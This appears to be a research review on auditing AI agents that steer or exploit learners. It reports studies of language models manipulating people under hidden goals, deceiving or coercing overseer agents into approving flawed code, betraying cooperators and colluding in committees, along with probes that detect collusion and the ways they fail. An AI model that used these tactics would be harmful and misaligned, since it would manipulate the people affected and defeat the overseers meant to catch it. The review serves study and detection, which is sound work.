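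No single price would have earned the first seller more than this mixture, so the seller has no ordinary regret. It does have swap regret, because it would have earned more by charging 0.60 instead of 0.66 each time it charged 0.66.

In that example the first seller has private information, but the 2025 refinement shows that the problem remains without it. Hartline and colleagues construct a market in which one seller uses a mean-based algorithm, which favors whatever has paid best on average. The other seller steers it into posting high prices for a substantial share of the rounds. Both earn more than they could in any competitive equilibrium, and the ordinary regret of both shrinks to zero. A regulator who tested for ordinary regret would therefore pass both the steering seller, which is a shaper, and its learner.

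### One price series, two costs

Even the stronger test has a gap, because the regulator doesn't know the seller's costs. In the market that Hartline and colleagues simulate, each buyer's values for the two sellers' goods are random numbers between 0 and 1. The buyer chooses whichever good is worth more to them after subtracting its price, or neither if both are priced above what they are worth to the buyer. Suppose that for 1,000 rounds the rival charges 0.65 and the audited seller charges 0.60. The table gives the seller's chance of a sale at four prices, and its average profit per round under two possible costs.

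| Price | Chance of a sale | Profit if cost is 0.1 | Profit if cost is 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.439 | 0.176 | 0.088 |
| 0.55 | 0.389 | 0.175 | 0.097 |
| **0.60** | 0.339 | 0.169 | 0.102 |
| 0.65 | 0.289 | 0.159 | 0.101 |

If the cost is 0.1, the seller should have charged 0.50. It gave up about 0.006 a round, or 6 over the whole series. If the cost is 0.3, then 0.60 was the best available price and the seller's regret is zero. The prices and sales are the same in both cases. A regulator who accepts any cost up to 0.15 would measure a regret of about 0.003, while one who accepts any cost up to 0.35 would find none.

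Hartline and colleagues found that this happens without anyone trying to deceive the regulator. They simulated two sellers with true costs of 0.1 and 0.2 that used Q-learning, a common trial-and-error learning method. The sellers usually settled on prices of 0.60 and 0.65, above the most profitable competitive equilibrium of 0.50 and 0.55. The first seller's algorithm had the correct cost throughout, but it settled on prices that would suit a seller with a higher cost. Its estimated regret was about 0.012 at its true cost but only about 0.003 at a cost of 0.3. With a threshold of 0.006, it would pass if the regulator considered 0.3 plausible.

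The 2024 proposal already conceded that sellers could act as if their costs were higher, or ignore information that would lead them to lower prices. Its defense was that regulators face the same difficulty with human sellers. That seems fair as a legal point, but it doesn't help the buyers.

In *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, a review of the field, Hartline (2026) describes play as revealing a set of preferences and regrets consistent with it. To narrow that set, the regulator needs information about costs from another source. It could investigate what is reasonable in the industry, or require pricing software suppliers to log the costs their customers enter.

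### When both sellers gain

A shaper might gain at the learner's expense, but in a market the two can also gain together at the buyers' expense. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) shows how easily this can happen.

In one model, two sellers with no costs offer the same good, and the buyer always buys one unit from the cheaper seller, at any price up to 1. Competition would push the price close to 0. One seller, the learner, sets its prices with a no-regret algorithm. The other, the optimizer, draws each price at random from a fixed distribution. It never reacts to the learner, so it can't be threatening to punish the learner for cutting its price.

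Suppose the optimizer draws its prices evenly between 0 and 1. If the learner charges $p$, it makes the sale with probability $1-p$ and earns $p(1-p)$ on average, which is highest when $p$ is 1/2. The learner therefore settles near 1/2 and averages 1/4 a round. The optimizer makes the sale whenever its price is below 1/2. This happens half the time, at an average price of 1/4, so the optimizer averages 1/8 a round. The buyer pays 3/8 on average, instead of almost nothing.

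An optimizer that chooses its distribution more carefully can do better. In numerical tests, the best fixed distribution earned each seller roughly 0.37, and the buyer paid about 0.74. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues also proved that if the optimizer does at least as well as it would by pricing uniformly at random, both sellers make a substantial profit. They comment that the optimizer is implicitly cooperating with the learner rather than really exploiting it.

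For the two sellers, this meets the definition of cooperative shaping, because their total payoff is higher than at competitive prices and the learner is better off. But the buyer gets one unit either way, so the sellers' entire gain came from the buyer. If the buyer counts as an agent, the surplus is zero. An auditor therefore has to decide whose payoffs to include, and a record of only the sellers' payoffs won't show who else was affected.

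A regret audit can detect this arrangement only if it covers both sellers. The learner may have no swap regret, but the optimizer has a lot, because it could have earned nearly 1/2 a round instead of 1/8 by always charging slightly less than the learner's price of 1/2. Hartline and colleagues make this point in the refined audit and note that two sellers can't both have vanishing swap regret while keeping prices above the competitive level.

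However, the optimizer could not have earned 1/2 a round for long, because the learner would have responded by cutting its price. Swap regret does not account for this response because it holds the learner's moves fixed. Hartline and colleagues think this is appropriate for markets. They regard it as a form of collusion when high prices make sense only because rivals would react, and they are wary of pricing algorithms that take such reactions into account.

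The same test would give perverse results in a prisoner's dilemma where nobody else is affected. Two tit-for-tat players who cooperate throughout each have a swap regret of 1 a round, so both would fail, while two players who always defect would pass. Low regret is a good sign in a market because buyers benefit when sellers compete. In other settings, an auditor who used it to screen for extractive shaping would penalize cooperation.

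### What low swap regret certifies

An auditor can measure the learner's swap regret instead of the shaper's. Deng and colleagues proved that a shaper can get no more than about its Stackelberg value from a learner with low swap regret. Their short proof shows why a record is enough.

We can sort the rounds by the learner's action and look at the shaper's mix of moves in each group. In some groups, the learner's action was a best reply to that mix. The shaper could have earned the same average payoff there by openly committing to the mix, so by definition it got no more than its Stackelberg value. In the other groups, the learner would have done better with another action. Every round in those groups adds to the learner's swap regret, so if that regret is low, the groups can't contain many rounds.

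In the three-action game, where the Stackelberg value is 0, the learner played Left for 110 rounds, while the shaper played Top 100 times and Bottom 10 times. No other action would have done better against that mix, and the shaper earned nothing in those rounds. All of the shaper's profit and all of the learner's swap regret came from the 90 rounds in which the learner played Right.

An auditor can check whether the learner's swap regret is low using only the moves and the learner's payoffs. If it is low, the auditor can rule out one kind of exploitation, in which the shaper leads the learner through a changing sequence of moves to get more than an open commitment would have earned. This holds whatever the shaper's payoffs are, and it is probably the strongest guarantee about shaping that a record can provide.

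Arunachaleswaran, Collina and Schneider (2024) proved in *Pareto-Optimal Algorithms for Learning in Games* that all algorithms that keep swap regret low in every case leave an opponent with the same set of achievable long-run outcomes. An auditor who knows that a learner belongs to this class therefore doesn't need to know which algorithm it uses. But a single record can't prove that it belongs, since the learner might have had high swap regret against a different shaper.

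Low swap regret doesn't make the outcome fair, because the Stackelberg value can itself be very one-sided. In Chicken, a learner that always swerves for a shaper that always goes straight has no swap regret, even though it gets 1 and the shaper gets 4. The guarantee also doesn't protect third parties, such as the buyers in the previous example.

High swap regret also does not show that the learner was harmed. If either of the two tit-for-tat players had kept its swap regret low, it would have ended up defecting and earning about 0 a round instead of 1. Arunachaleswaran, Collina and Schneider point to work on contracts in which both sides also do better when the learner uses an algorithm that the other side can manipulate. A learner that guards against every manipulative shaper also gives up what a helpful shaper could have taught it.

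### The case for whole trajectories

In *Position*, a paper for the machine learning conference ICML, Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026) make the general argument for behavioral tests. They object to judging AI agents by results alone. Two negotiators might win their clients the same discount, one by looking for shared interests and the other by making threats. A score that records only the discount can't distinguish them, but it is often possible to tell them apart from the full trajectory, which is the sequence of actions that led to the result.

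In the 100-round prisoner's dilemma, both players' totals would have been the same if the shaper had scattered its 30 defections at random. Only the sequence of moves shows that it cooperated for the first 70 rounds and defected for the last 30. Extortion and swap regret also can't be determined from the totals.

Cherep and colleagues define a good behavioral test as one that gives different results for any two policies that differ in the property of interest. This standard is sound, but such a test may not exist for every property. For example, a shaper's actions can reveal whether its policy is to retaliate after a defection, but shapers with different purposes can follow the same policy.

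The outcome sense of "extractive" doesn't fit the definition because it isn't a property of the shaper's policy. It also depends on the learner's alternatives, which even a perfect description of the shaper doesn't include.

Cherep and colleagues want auditors to go beyond existing records. Much of their program consists of deliberately changing an agent's environment to see how its behavior changes. In one project, they intercepted web pages on their way to AI shopping agents and altered details such as prices and ratings. The agents were far more sensitive to these details than human shoppers, a difference that could not have been established as firmly by watching the agents shop on unaltered pages.

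## Controlled tests of what the learner would have earned

An auditor who can rerun a learner can also run a full controlled test, pairing copies of the learner with different partners and comparing the results. The auditor needs a working copy of the learner and permission to run the shaper, which is more than a behavioral audit allows, but doesn't need the shaper's code, training or internal states.

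### Copying the learner

The test has five steps:

1. Save the learner at one moment, with everything that affects how it will learn, such as its policy, its memory of earlier rounds and the size of its update steps.
2. Make identical copies. Pair one with the shaper, one with a naive partner and one with a reference cooperator, which is a partner that reciprocates cooperation. Use the same random draws in every run, then repeat with fresh ones.
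3. Keep all the runs going past the point where exploiting the learner would pay.
4. Add up what both sides earned over each whole run, and compare the totals.
5. Repeat everything with learners that adapt more slowly and more quickly.

Suppose a learner starts out cooperating in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. It keeps cooperating with a partner that reciprocates, but switches to defecting after its partner defects steadily for ten games. The shaper plays tit-for-tat for 90 games and then defects for ten. The naive partner has already learned to defect, and it has no reason to stop when the learner cooperates regardless. The reference cooperator plays tit-for-tat. The table adds up each side's average payoff per round over the games.

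| Partner | Learner after 90 games | Partner after 90 games | Learner after 100 games | Partner after 100 games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shaper | 90 | 90 | 80 | 110 |
| Naive partner | −10 | 20 | −10 | 20 |
| Tit-for-tat | 90 | 90 | 100 | 100 |

After 90 games, the shaper is indistinguishable from tit-for-tat. After 100, the copy of the learner that played the shaper is 90 ahead of the copy that played the naive partner and 20 behind the copy that played tit-for-tat. The shaper earned only 10 more than tit-for-tat did, so its final defections lowered the pair's total by 10.

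The run with the naive partner measures the naive-partner baseline. The run with tit-for-tat comes closer to a moral baseline, because it measures what the learner would have earned with a partner that treated it fairly. If the learner had something else to do, the auditor can add a run with no partner. The other baselines discussed earlier come from the payoff table or the record and need no extra run. The test supplies both the 90 and the 20, but the auditor still has to decide which one matters.

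The reference cooperator has to reciprocate. A learner paired with an unconditional cooperator would probably discover that defecting earns 2 a round, and compared with that score even tit-for-tat would look extractive. But a learner that starts out defecting might never discover that tit-for-tat rewards cooperation, and would then score about 0. The run measures what this learner would have earned, which may be much less than a better learner could earn.

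How long the test should run depends on the shaper's plan. In one auction that Braverman and colleagues describe, a buyer who values each item at 1/2 gets the items free for the first half of the game. A test that stopped there would show the buyer gaining 1/2 in every round and would miss the overcharging that follows. If the developer reveals how many games the shaper trained over, the auditor should run the test for at least that many games.

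The learner's lead over a baseline also limits how soon it can fall below that baseline. After 90 games, the learner is 100 ahead of the naive-partner baseline. It can lose at most 1 of that lead per game, so the shaper would need at least 100 more games to erase it. The learner has no lead over the tit-for-tat baseline, so it can fall below that one in the next game.

The learner's speed can matter as much as the length of the test. Suppose the learner tolerates $k$ games of defection, and the shaper defects in exactly the last $k$ of the 100 games. The learner then earns $100 - 2k$, which is 98 if it reacts after one game and 20 if it takes 40. An auditor who tested only the fast learner would find a loss of 2 compared with tit-for-tat and might dismiss the difference.

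The naive-partner baseline gives an odd result for slow learners. A learner that never stops cooperating loses 100 to the shaper, which can defect from the start, and also loses 100 to the naive partner. By this baseline, the shaper has done the learner no harm, even though no learner fares worse.

### A partial test with language models

Garcia Segura and colleagues ran comparisons close to the first two. They trained a small language model as a learner, once with a naive partner and once with a shaper, and then had each trained pair play 100 more games. Besides the prisoner's dilemma and Chicken, they used matching pennies, in which one player wins whatever the other loses, and the stag hunt, in which both players do best by hunting a stag together but hunting a hare alone is safer. The table gives average payoffs per round.

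| Game | Learner with naive partner | Learner with shaper | Change for the learner | Change for the partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.0 | 0.1 | −0.9 | +3.0 |
| Matching pennies | 0.0 | −1.0 | −1.0 | +1.0 |
| Chicken | 2.0 | 1.0 | −1.0 | +1.0 |
| Stag hunt | 1.3 | 4.0 | +2.7 | +2.7 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, the shaper doubled the pair's total payoff but left the learner worse off. In the stag hunt, both players gained a lot.

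The figure of 2.0 for Chicken is an average over runs that ended in two different ways. In each run with a naive partner, one side settled on swerving and got about 1, while the other went straight and got about 3. With the shaper, the learner always ended up swerving, so it lost about 2 in the runs where it would otherwise have gone straight and nothing in the rest. Averages don't show in which runs the learner lost, so the protocol pairs runs that use the same random draws.

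The payoffs also come from games played after training, so they leave out what the learner earned while the shaper was still cooperating with it. A learner that spent a long time near 3 per round before falling to 0.1 could have earned more overall than the naive-partner baseline. Since there was no run with a reciprocating partner, the experiment doesn't show what the learner would have earned from fair dealing.

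Garcia Segura and colleagues tested versions of the learner that initially cooperated about 75%, 50% and 25% of the time. These earned 0.01, 0.04 and 0.07 a round in the prisoner's dilemma, all far below the 1 they would have earned with a naive partner, so the result doesn't depend on how often the learner cooperated at the start. It may still depend on the learner being a two-billion-parameter model, the only one they tested.

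### Learners that nobody can copy

An auditor can't restore a person to an earlier state, but can still estimate an average effect by randomly assigning many people to the shaper or to another partner. *Path-specific harm decomposition* (2026) explains that such a trial doesn't show how each person would have fared with the other partner, so it generally can't count the people who were harmed.

It can put limits on that number. Suppose each person does either well or badly. Let $p_0$ be the share who do well without the shaper, $p_1$ the share who do well with it, and $h$ the share harmed, meaning those who would have done well without the shaper but do badly with it. Everyone in this last group belongs both to the $p_0$ who do well without the shaper and to the $1 - p_1$ who do badly with it, so $h$ can't exceed either share. If fewer people do well with the shaper than without it, at least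 the difference must have been harmed. Together,

$$\max(0,\; p_0 - p_1) \;\le\; h \;\le\; \min(p_0,\; 1 - p_1).$$

If half of learners do well with the shaper and half do well without it, the share harmed can be anything from 0 to 50%. If the shaper raises the share who do well from 50% to 70%, it may still have harmed up to 30%. The upper limit becomes reassuring only when nearly everyone does well with the shaper. If 95% do, the shaper can have harmed at most 5%.

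Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, proved that these are the tightest limits the data allow, and that the exact share is knowable only in special cases, such as when everyone in one group has the same outcome. He also showed that background information can narrow the range. Suppose half the people are newcomers. Without the shaper, 20% of the newcomers and 80% of the others do well. With the shaper, 80% of the newcomers and 20% of the others do. Half of all people do well either way, so the average effect is zero. But applying the limits to each group separately shows that the shaper harms 0 to 20% of the newcomers and 60 to 80% of the others, or 30 to 50% of everyone.

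Kallus applied the method to an experiment with job seekers in France. Moving people from privately run to publicly run counseling slightly raised the share who found work within six months. Without background information, it was possible that the move harmed nobody. Adding that information raised the lower limit on the share harmed above zero, even after allowing for sampling error. Some people must therefore have missed out on work they would otherwise have found, though the method doesn't show who they were.

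Anyone who relies on average effects to decide what is safe can miss harm to individuals. *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* (2026) describes a treatment that is beneficial on average for ten people with the same recorded characteristics but harms five of them.

Counting the people harmed also has a drawback when there are more than two options. *Counterfactual Harm: A Counter-argument* (Sawant and Stensrud, 2025) illustrates it with three hypothetical tuberculosis treatments, whose outcomes are ranked from 1 (death) to 6 (full cure with no side effects).

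| Option | Results |
|---|---|
| No treatment | 1 for a sixth of patients, 4 for the rest |
| Strong antibiotics | 2 for half, 5 for half |
| Weak antibiotics | 3 for five sixths, 6 for the rest |

Strong antibiotics are better than no treatment for at least half the patients, and weak antibiotics are better than strong ones for at least half, but weak antibiotics are worse than no treatment for at least two thirds. Ranking the three options by how many patients do better therefore produces a circle. The same could happen if an auditor compared a shaper, a naive partner and a reciprocator by counting the learners each left worse off, even if copying the learners had revealed how every learner did with every partner.

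Sawant and Stensrud recommend comparing averages instead, which can't produce a circular ranking. Here all three options average 3.5. But averages let one learner's gain cancel another's loss. It seems better to use averages to rank the partners and then report the share of learners harmed relative to a single baseline chosen before the test.

### Manipulating people

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine studies in which Google DeepMind researchers used random assignment to test manipulation by a language model on 10,101 people in the United States, the United Kingdom and India. Participants gave an opinion on a public policy, a choice of investments or a choice of health supplements. A third of them then read cards arguing for one side. The others discussed the question with Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of moving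 them toward one side. The researchers also instructed the model to use manipulative techniques in half of these conversations and not to deceive in the other half.

Akbulut and colleagues distinguish two kinds of harm from manipulation. The process is harmful because it bypasses people's ability to reason, whether or not the manipulation works. The outcome is harmful if people change what they believe or do to their disadvantage. To measure the process, they had another language model look for eight manipulative cues, such as appeals to fear and false urgency. To measure outcomes, they recorded changes of opinion and offered people real choices about their bonus payments, such as whether to donate some of the money.

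The table shows how many people changed sides, among those who began on the side opposed to the cards or the model.

| Subject | Cards | Model with a hidden goal | Model told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Finance | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Health | 46% | 41% | 55% |

Akbulut and colleagues counted manipulative cues only in the public policy conversations. There, instructing the model to manipulate raised the share of responses containing a cue from 8.8% to 30.3%, but the share of people who changed sides rose only from 46% to 49%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less persuasion, while disparaging other groups was associated with more. An auditor who read only the transcripts would correctly conclude that one version of the model was more manipulative, but would be wrong to infer that it had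 changed many more minds.

The reasoning that limits the share harmed also limits the share who changed sides because of the model. In the public policy studies, 31% changed sides after reading the cards and 46% after talking to the model that had only a hidden goal. Ignoring sampling error, between 14% and 46% of these participants changed sides with the model but wouldn't have with the cards.

That comparison depends heavily on the cards, which were one-sided. They were unusually persuasive in the health studies, where they appeared as reviews from a focus group. Among people who were neutral or already leaned the right way, 58% became firmer in their view after reading the health cards, compared with 50% after talking to the model with a hidden goal. Compared with balanced cards, the same conversations might have looked much more effective.

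No participant talked to a model that was only trying to help them decide, which would have been the closest match to a naive partner. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of the hidden goal from the effect of having a conversation. Akbulut and colleagues did include a helpful model in conversations with simulated participants. It used manipulative cues in 1.9% of its responses, compared with 22.3% for the model with a hidden goal and 64.5% for the one told to manipulate.

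The outcomes also aren't losses relative to a baseline payoff. The funds and supplements were fictitious, because deliberately causing real harm would have been unethical, and someone who changes sides may be better off. The process measure has weaknesses too. The language model used to detect cues was 95% accurate on clear examples but agreed with human raters on only 57% of a set of mostly borderline cases.

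### Influence between AI agents

Ethics limits experiments on AI agents much less than experiments on people. Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Inter-Agent Influence*, had one agent try to influence another in five settings. In three of them, the first agent asked an overseer agent to approve something the overseer had good reason to reject, such as code with a security flaw. The experimenters told the first agent to persuade, deceive or coerce, and compared the results with baseline runs without such instructions. Instructions to deceive raised the approval rate by 31.2 percentage points on average, instructions to persuade by 18.9, and instructions to coerce by 5.7.

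Part of this increase may have nothing to do with influence. A baseline run ended with the overseer's first decision, while in the other runs the first agent could try again after a rejection, with each side sending up to four messages. If an overseer had an independent 10% chance of approving each request, a single request would be approved 10% of the time, and at least one of four requests would be approved 34% of the time. Real overseers' decisions probably aren't independent, so the distortion should be smaller than this. A cleaner test would have given the baseline agent the same number of attempts. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates include this effect.

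The techniques also overlapped. In the oversight settings, 57% of the runs meant to test persuasion contained a false claim, compared with 3.5% of baseline runs, even though the persuasion instructions forbade false claims. The 18.9 points therefore measure the effect of telling an agent to persuade, rather than the effect of honest persuasion. Smith and colleagues also didn't control for whether the agents recognized that they were being tested.

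Another setting, where two agents negotiate a meeting time, shows why an auditor should look at both sides' payoffs. The first agent got its preferred time in 2.7% of baseline runs and in 36.3% of runs when instructed to persuade. But 34.9% of the persuasion runs ended with no meeting, which was worse for both sides. On average, the first agent gained almost nothing from persuasion. With deception, it got its preferred time in 69.7% of runs, and only 13.4% ended with no meeting.

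*Fig* (Gu, Wang and Ouporov, 2026), by contrast, presents a system for finding out which agents will misbehave when they have the chance. The system turns a plain description of a behavior into games that might elicit it. It selects existing games or invents new ones, then alters the rules, the other players or the instructions so that the behavior could benefit the agent. It produced 28 usable scenarios for exploitation, and five language models played each one three times. The models attempted exploitation at an average rate of 30.3%, and at least one model attempted it in 20 of the scenarios.

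Only seven of these scenarios had a matching control game without the added temptation. In those seven, the temptation raised the attempt rate by 20 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 to 44. This is decent evidence of some effect, but very weak evidence about its size.

Gu and colleagues define exploitation as taking advantage of a loophole, an oversight or a gap between the stated rules and the enforced ones. By this definition, an agent that found a harmless loophole would count as exploitative, but one that lured a learner into cooperating and then defected within the rules might not. The second agent better fits their category of betrayal, which means abandoning an established cooperative arrangement when that becomes advantageous. The models attempted betrayal at an average rate of 49.7%. In the eight scenarios with controls, the estimated effect of the temptation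 was 9 points, with an interval from −15 to 32.

Human reviewers found that the models sometimes misunderstood the games. In one game, a player mistook the number of occupants on a grid for a signal about payoffs and wrongly concluded that an ally had betrayed it. Such a player could seem to retaliate or conspire when it had only misunderstood the game. Reviewers also often thought a scenario did not make clear where ordinary play ended and the target behavior began.

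*Fig*'s controls remove the temptation but keep the same agent, which shows what makes the agent try to exploit others. Even a perfect version of *Fig* would not measure what the others lose, because that requires keeping the game the same and replacing the agent, as in the copied-learner test. The two tests could work well together if an experimenter used *Fig* to find the games in which a shaper misbehaves and then used copies of the learner to measure the damage.

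### Later games and other learners

A shaper can affect a learner long after they part. In the example with 100 games, the copy that met the shaper has just switched to defecting. If it keeps defecting with new partners and next meets a tit-for-tat player, it will earn about 0 a game until it learns to cooperate, while the copy that met tit-for-tat goes on earning 1. Each such game adds 1 to the learner's loss, which the test's totals leave out. The auditor can catch some of this loss by giving all the copies the same new partner afterward and continuing to count their earnings. With people, this means following them for months, whereas Akbulut and colleagues measured opinions right after the conversation.

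The findings may also not hold for other learners. Akbulut and colleagues found that people in India responded differently from people in the United Kingdom or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons. In the scheduling negotiations of Smith and colleagues, persuasion lowered the first agent's score in five of the six pairings where the second agent was Claude Sonnet 4.6, which tended to offer a compromise that the first agent then refused. Persuasion raised the score in seven of the twelve pairings where the second agent was one of the other two models.

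A shaper's conduct in one task also does not reliably predict its conduct in another. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (Zaman, Nordby and Heiding, 2026) tested six language models in 13,590 scenarios and ranked them by how manipulative they were in each of five tasks. The average correlation between the rankings was close to zero, at 0.055. The model that was most manipulative in debates was the least manipulative in sales. With only six models, the correlation between any two tasks could be far off, but a strong general tendency to manipulate should have raised the average.

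Incentives explained some of the variation. In a bargaining task, the models could claim a larger share of a resource by overstating how much they valued it. As Zaman and colleagues raised the penalty for overstating, five of the six models did it less often, while the sixth, a Llama model, barely changed. A shaper that behaves well in a test where exploitation earns little may therefore behave differently with a learner it can gain more by exploiting.

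## Evidence from the shaper's internal states

A shaper's behavior in one test is a poor guide to its behavior in another, so an auditor might also want to examine the trained agent's internal states. These could show what the agent learned to aim for, while the reward code shows what training encouraged.

To establish an extractive purpose, the auditor would have to find that the shaper represents how the learner will change in response to its moves, that it expects the learner to lose as a result, and that it chooses its moves because of this. The shaper that played tit-for-tat for 90 games and then defected for ten faced a learner that needs ten games of steady defection before it stops cooperating. The auditor might find a state inside the shaper that encodes this ten-game delay, but a partner that never exploits anyone could have the same state, because knowing how a learner reacts is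 generally useful. The auditor might also find that the shaper expects the learner to earn −1 a round during those ten games, but that prediction might not affect the shaper's choice of moves.

The auditor would learn more by changing the state. Suppose the auditor changed it so that the shaper predicted the learner would stop cooperating after a single game of defection. A shaper that acts on this prediction would delay its first defection from game 91 to game 100, while one that had only learned to defect from game 91 onward would still start at game 91.

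### Three grades of evidence

The weakest internal evidence is a signal that correlates with the property of interest in the setting where researchers found it. The evidence is stronger if the correlation holds with new games, partners and instructions. It is strongest if researchers change the internal state and the shaping changes as they predicted.

Researchers usually look for such signals with a linear probe. As a neural network processes an input, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. If $h$ is the list of activations, $w$ the list of weights and $b$ a constant, the probe's estimate is

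$$P(\text{yes}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}.$$

For example, a probe might use only two activations, with weights of 2 and −1 and $b = 0$. Activations of (1.5, 1) then give a total of 2 and a probability of 88%, while (0.5, 2) give a total of −1 and a probability of 27%. To choose the weights, researchers collect activations from many cases where they know the answer and find the weights that best separate "yes" from "no". This doesn't change the network. The researchers then test the probe on new cases.

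*A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) illustrates the difference between finding information in a network and showing that the network uses it with Othello-GPT, which predicts legal moves in the board game Othello. Probes can reconstruct the board from the network's activations, so the information is there. To test whether the network used it, researchers altered the activations to represent a different board, and the predicted moves shifted toward moves legal on that board.

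*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) used a probe to decode an agent's plan for where to walk and push boxes a few steps ahead. Editing the agent's internal state changed the decoded plan.

Interventions are harder to interpret when another agent responds. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that changing an action changes the history that later decisions depend on, so researchers have to rerun the rest of the game. With a shaper, they would also have to rerun the learner's updates.

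### Models of the other player

No published study seems to have looked inside a trained shaper for a representation of the learner's future updates. The closest work is *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026), which probed three language models for what they had inferred about an opponent. In one experiment, the models played repeated two-action games against an opponent that chose its actions with fixed probabilities. The probes estimated those probabilities more accurately than the models did when asked.

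A simple predictor given only the game's visible information estimated the opponent's odds of playing each action almost as well as the probes did, since those odds are close to how often the opponent has already played each action. But the predictor stayed near chance on harder questions, such as which of two described types the opponent belonged to. On those questions, the probes must have been detecting something the models had inferred.

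Sobotka and colleagues then pushed the activations toward a different belief about the opponent. This moved the models' play in the expected direction in about 70% of trials, compared with 50% by chance. They calculated that a player who responded optimally to the probe's estimate would have earned more than the model did in about 95% of games, so the models made poor use of the useful information they had about their opponents. An auditor who finds a prediction of the learner's losses inside a shaper therefore can't assume that the shaper acted on it.

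The opponents in these games never learned. The language-model shapers trained by Garcia Segura and colleagues would be well suited to an experiment with opponents that do. The learner they play against sees only the rules and the last pair of moves, so its policy in the prisoner's dilemma consists of five probabilities of cooperating. Researchers could compute the learner's next update and check whether a probe on the shaper predicts that update better than the past moves do. They could then edit the prediction in the shaper and let both agents keep playing.

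### Probes for collusion

Work on collusion among language models has gone further. Like an extractive shaper, colluding agents pursue a plan at someone else's expense, and their visible conduct may not reveal it. In *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, Rose, Cullen and colleagues (2026) tested probes on four open-weight models, including Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B. They wrote 50 scenarios in which a committee of four agents votes between two options. In half the runs, some agents had private instructions and a private channel for steering the vote toward the worse option.

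A linear probe gave each agent a score, and several rules combined the four scores into a single score for the group. One rule took the highest score, for example, and another took the gap between the top two agents and the rest. Rose and colleagues report the results as AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen colluding run scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

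Every model reached 1.00 on committee scenarios from fields left out of the probe's training. Without any training on blackjack, the probes also worked in a game where one player counted cards and signaled the count to another through innocent-looking table talk. The best method for each model scored at least 0.99 there.

The probes performed worse in six other kinds of scenario, such as sabotaged code reviews and stock manipulation. With false alarms limited to 1% of honest runs, the best method caught 38% of the colluding ones. Rose and colleagues also tested the probes on agents that nobody had told to collude. These agents sometimes approved each other's work even though a technical fault prevented them from checking it. Three of the five methods did no better than chance, and the best scored 0.73.

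### What the probes were detecting

In the committee tests, every colluder had instructions to collude and no honest agent did, so a probe could score perfectly by detecting the instructions rather than the agent's decision. Mohsin and Rahman (2026) tested this in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* by adding agents that received the same instructions but refused. The table shows how well different probes separated colluders from these refusers before the vote.

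| Probe | Instructions | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Method of Rose and colleagues | present | 0.46 |
| Trained with refusers among the honest examples | present | 1.00 |
| Trained with refusers among the honest examples | removed | 0.61 |
| Trained on agents' own decisions | present | 0.93 |
| Trained on agents' own decisions | removed | 0.73 |

The original method did no better than chance. Another published detector, which Mohsin and Rahman rebuilt, flagged 88% of colluders and 85% of refusers. Training a probe with refusers seemed to separate the two groups, but the refusers' prompts contained an extra sentence saying they had declined. When Mohsin and Rahman removed the instructions and private messages and rescored the same public messages, most of the separation disappeared.

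Removing the text also gave the probe inputs unlike its training data, which may explain part of the drop. But a probe trained on agents' free choices kept more of its accuracy. These agents all had the same prompt and decided for themselves whether to join in, so the probe couldn't use the instructions to tell those who joined from those who refused.

A second pitfall is scoring a run after the vote. A rule that only checked whether agents voted for the colluders' option reached 0.99 but was useless before the vote. The equivalent mistake with the 100-round shaper would be to test a probe after round 71, when the shaper has already started defecting.

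The third pitfall concerns claims that probes are better than monitors that read the conversation. In 57% of the committee attempts, no colluder argued publicly for the target option before the vote. With false alarms limited to 1%, the best monitor Mohsin and Rahman could build from the agents' public positions caught 5% of attempts, while the probe trained with refusers caught 86%. The gap is weak evidence about how good text monitors are, because the public record contained so little for them to detect. The first 70 rounds of the 100-round game would give a text monitor just as little evidence.

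Some of the evidence survives these checks. The score of 0.73 suggests that activations contain something about the decision itself, though the probe trained on decisions caught at most 45% of committee attempts at the 1% false-alarm limit. Mohsin and Rahman also trained a collusive goal into a model's weights without mentioning it in any prompt. Probes separated agents with these weights from agents given honest training, with scores of 0.995 and 0.93. However, the probes may have detected traces of how the colluders' training messages were written rather than a goal.

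Interventions also provide some evidence. When Mohsin and Rahman erased the probe's direction from the colluders' activations, collusion succeeded in 26% of runs instead of 41%. Erasing a random direction had no such effect. But adding the probe's direction to refusers didn't make them collude, so the direction seems to contribute to collusion without being enough to cause it.

These results give limited support for using probes on shapers. Garcia Segura and colleagues did not tell their shapers to exploit learners, and collusion probes do worst on uninstructed behavior. On another set of conversations with uninstructed collusion, Mohsin and Rahman's probe scored 0.50. A program that counted words scored 0.89, because those agents discussed their collusion openly.

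### Reading words from the activations

A probe gives one number, which may not tell an auditor much about what the agent is thinking. The Jacobian lens instead turns activations into words that the model is disposed to use. To build one, researchers measure how small changes in a layer's activations affect the final layer, and average these effects over many prompts to get a matrix $J$. If $u_c$ is the list of weights that the model uses to score word $c$ at its final layer, the word's score for the activations $h$ is roughly

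$$u_c \cdot (Jh).$$

The "J-space" consists of the activation patterns that a small number of such words can account for.

Molinari and Bettineschi (2026), in *Multi-Agent Collusion and the J-Space*, applied the lens to DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a 284-billion-parameter model, in the committee scenarios of Rose and colleagues. Just before the agents replied, words of misrepresentation, concealment or remorse ranked among the top ten in at least one middle layer for 86 of 100 colluders, compared with 33 of the same 100 agents when they had honest instructions. Words of remorse, such as "apologize" and "regret", appeared for 51 of the colluders and only three of the agents with honest instructions.

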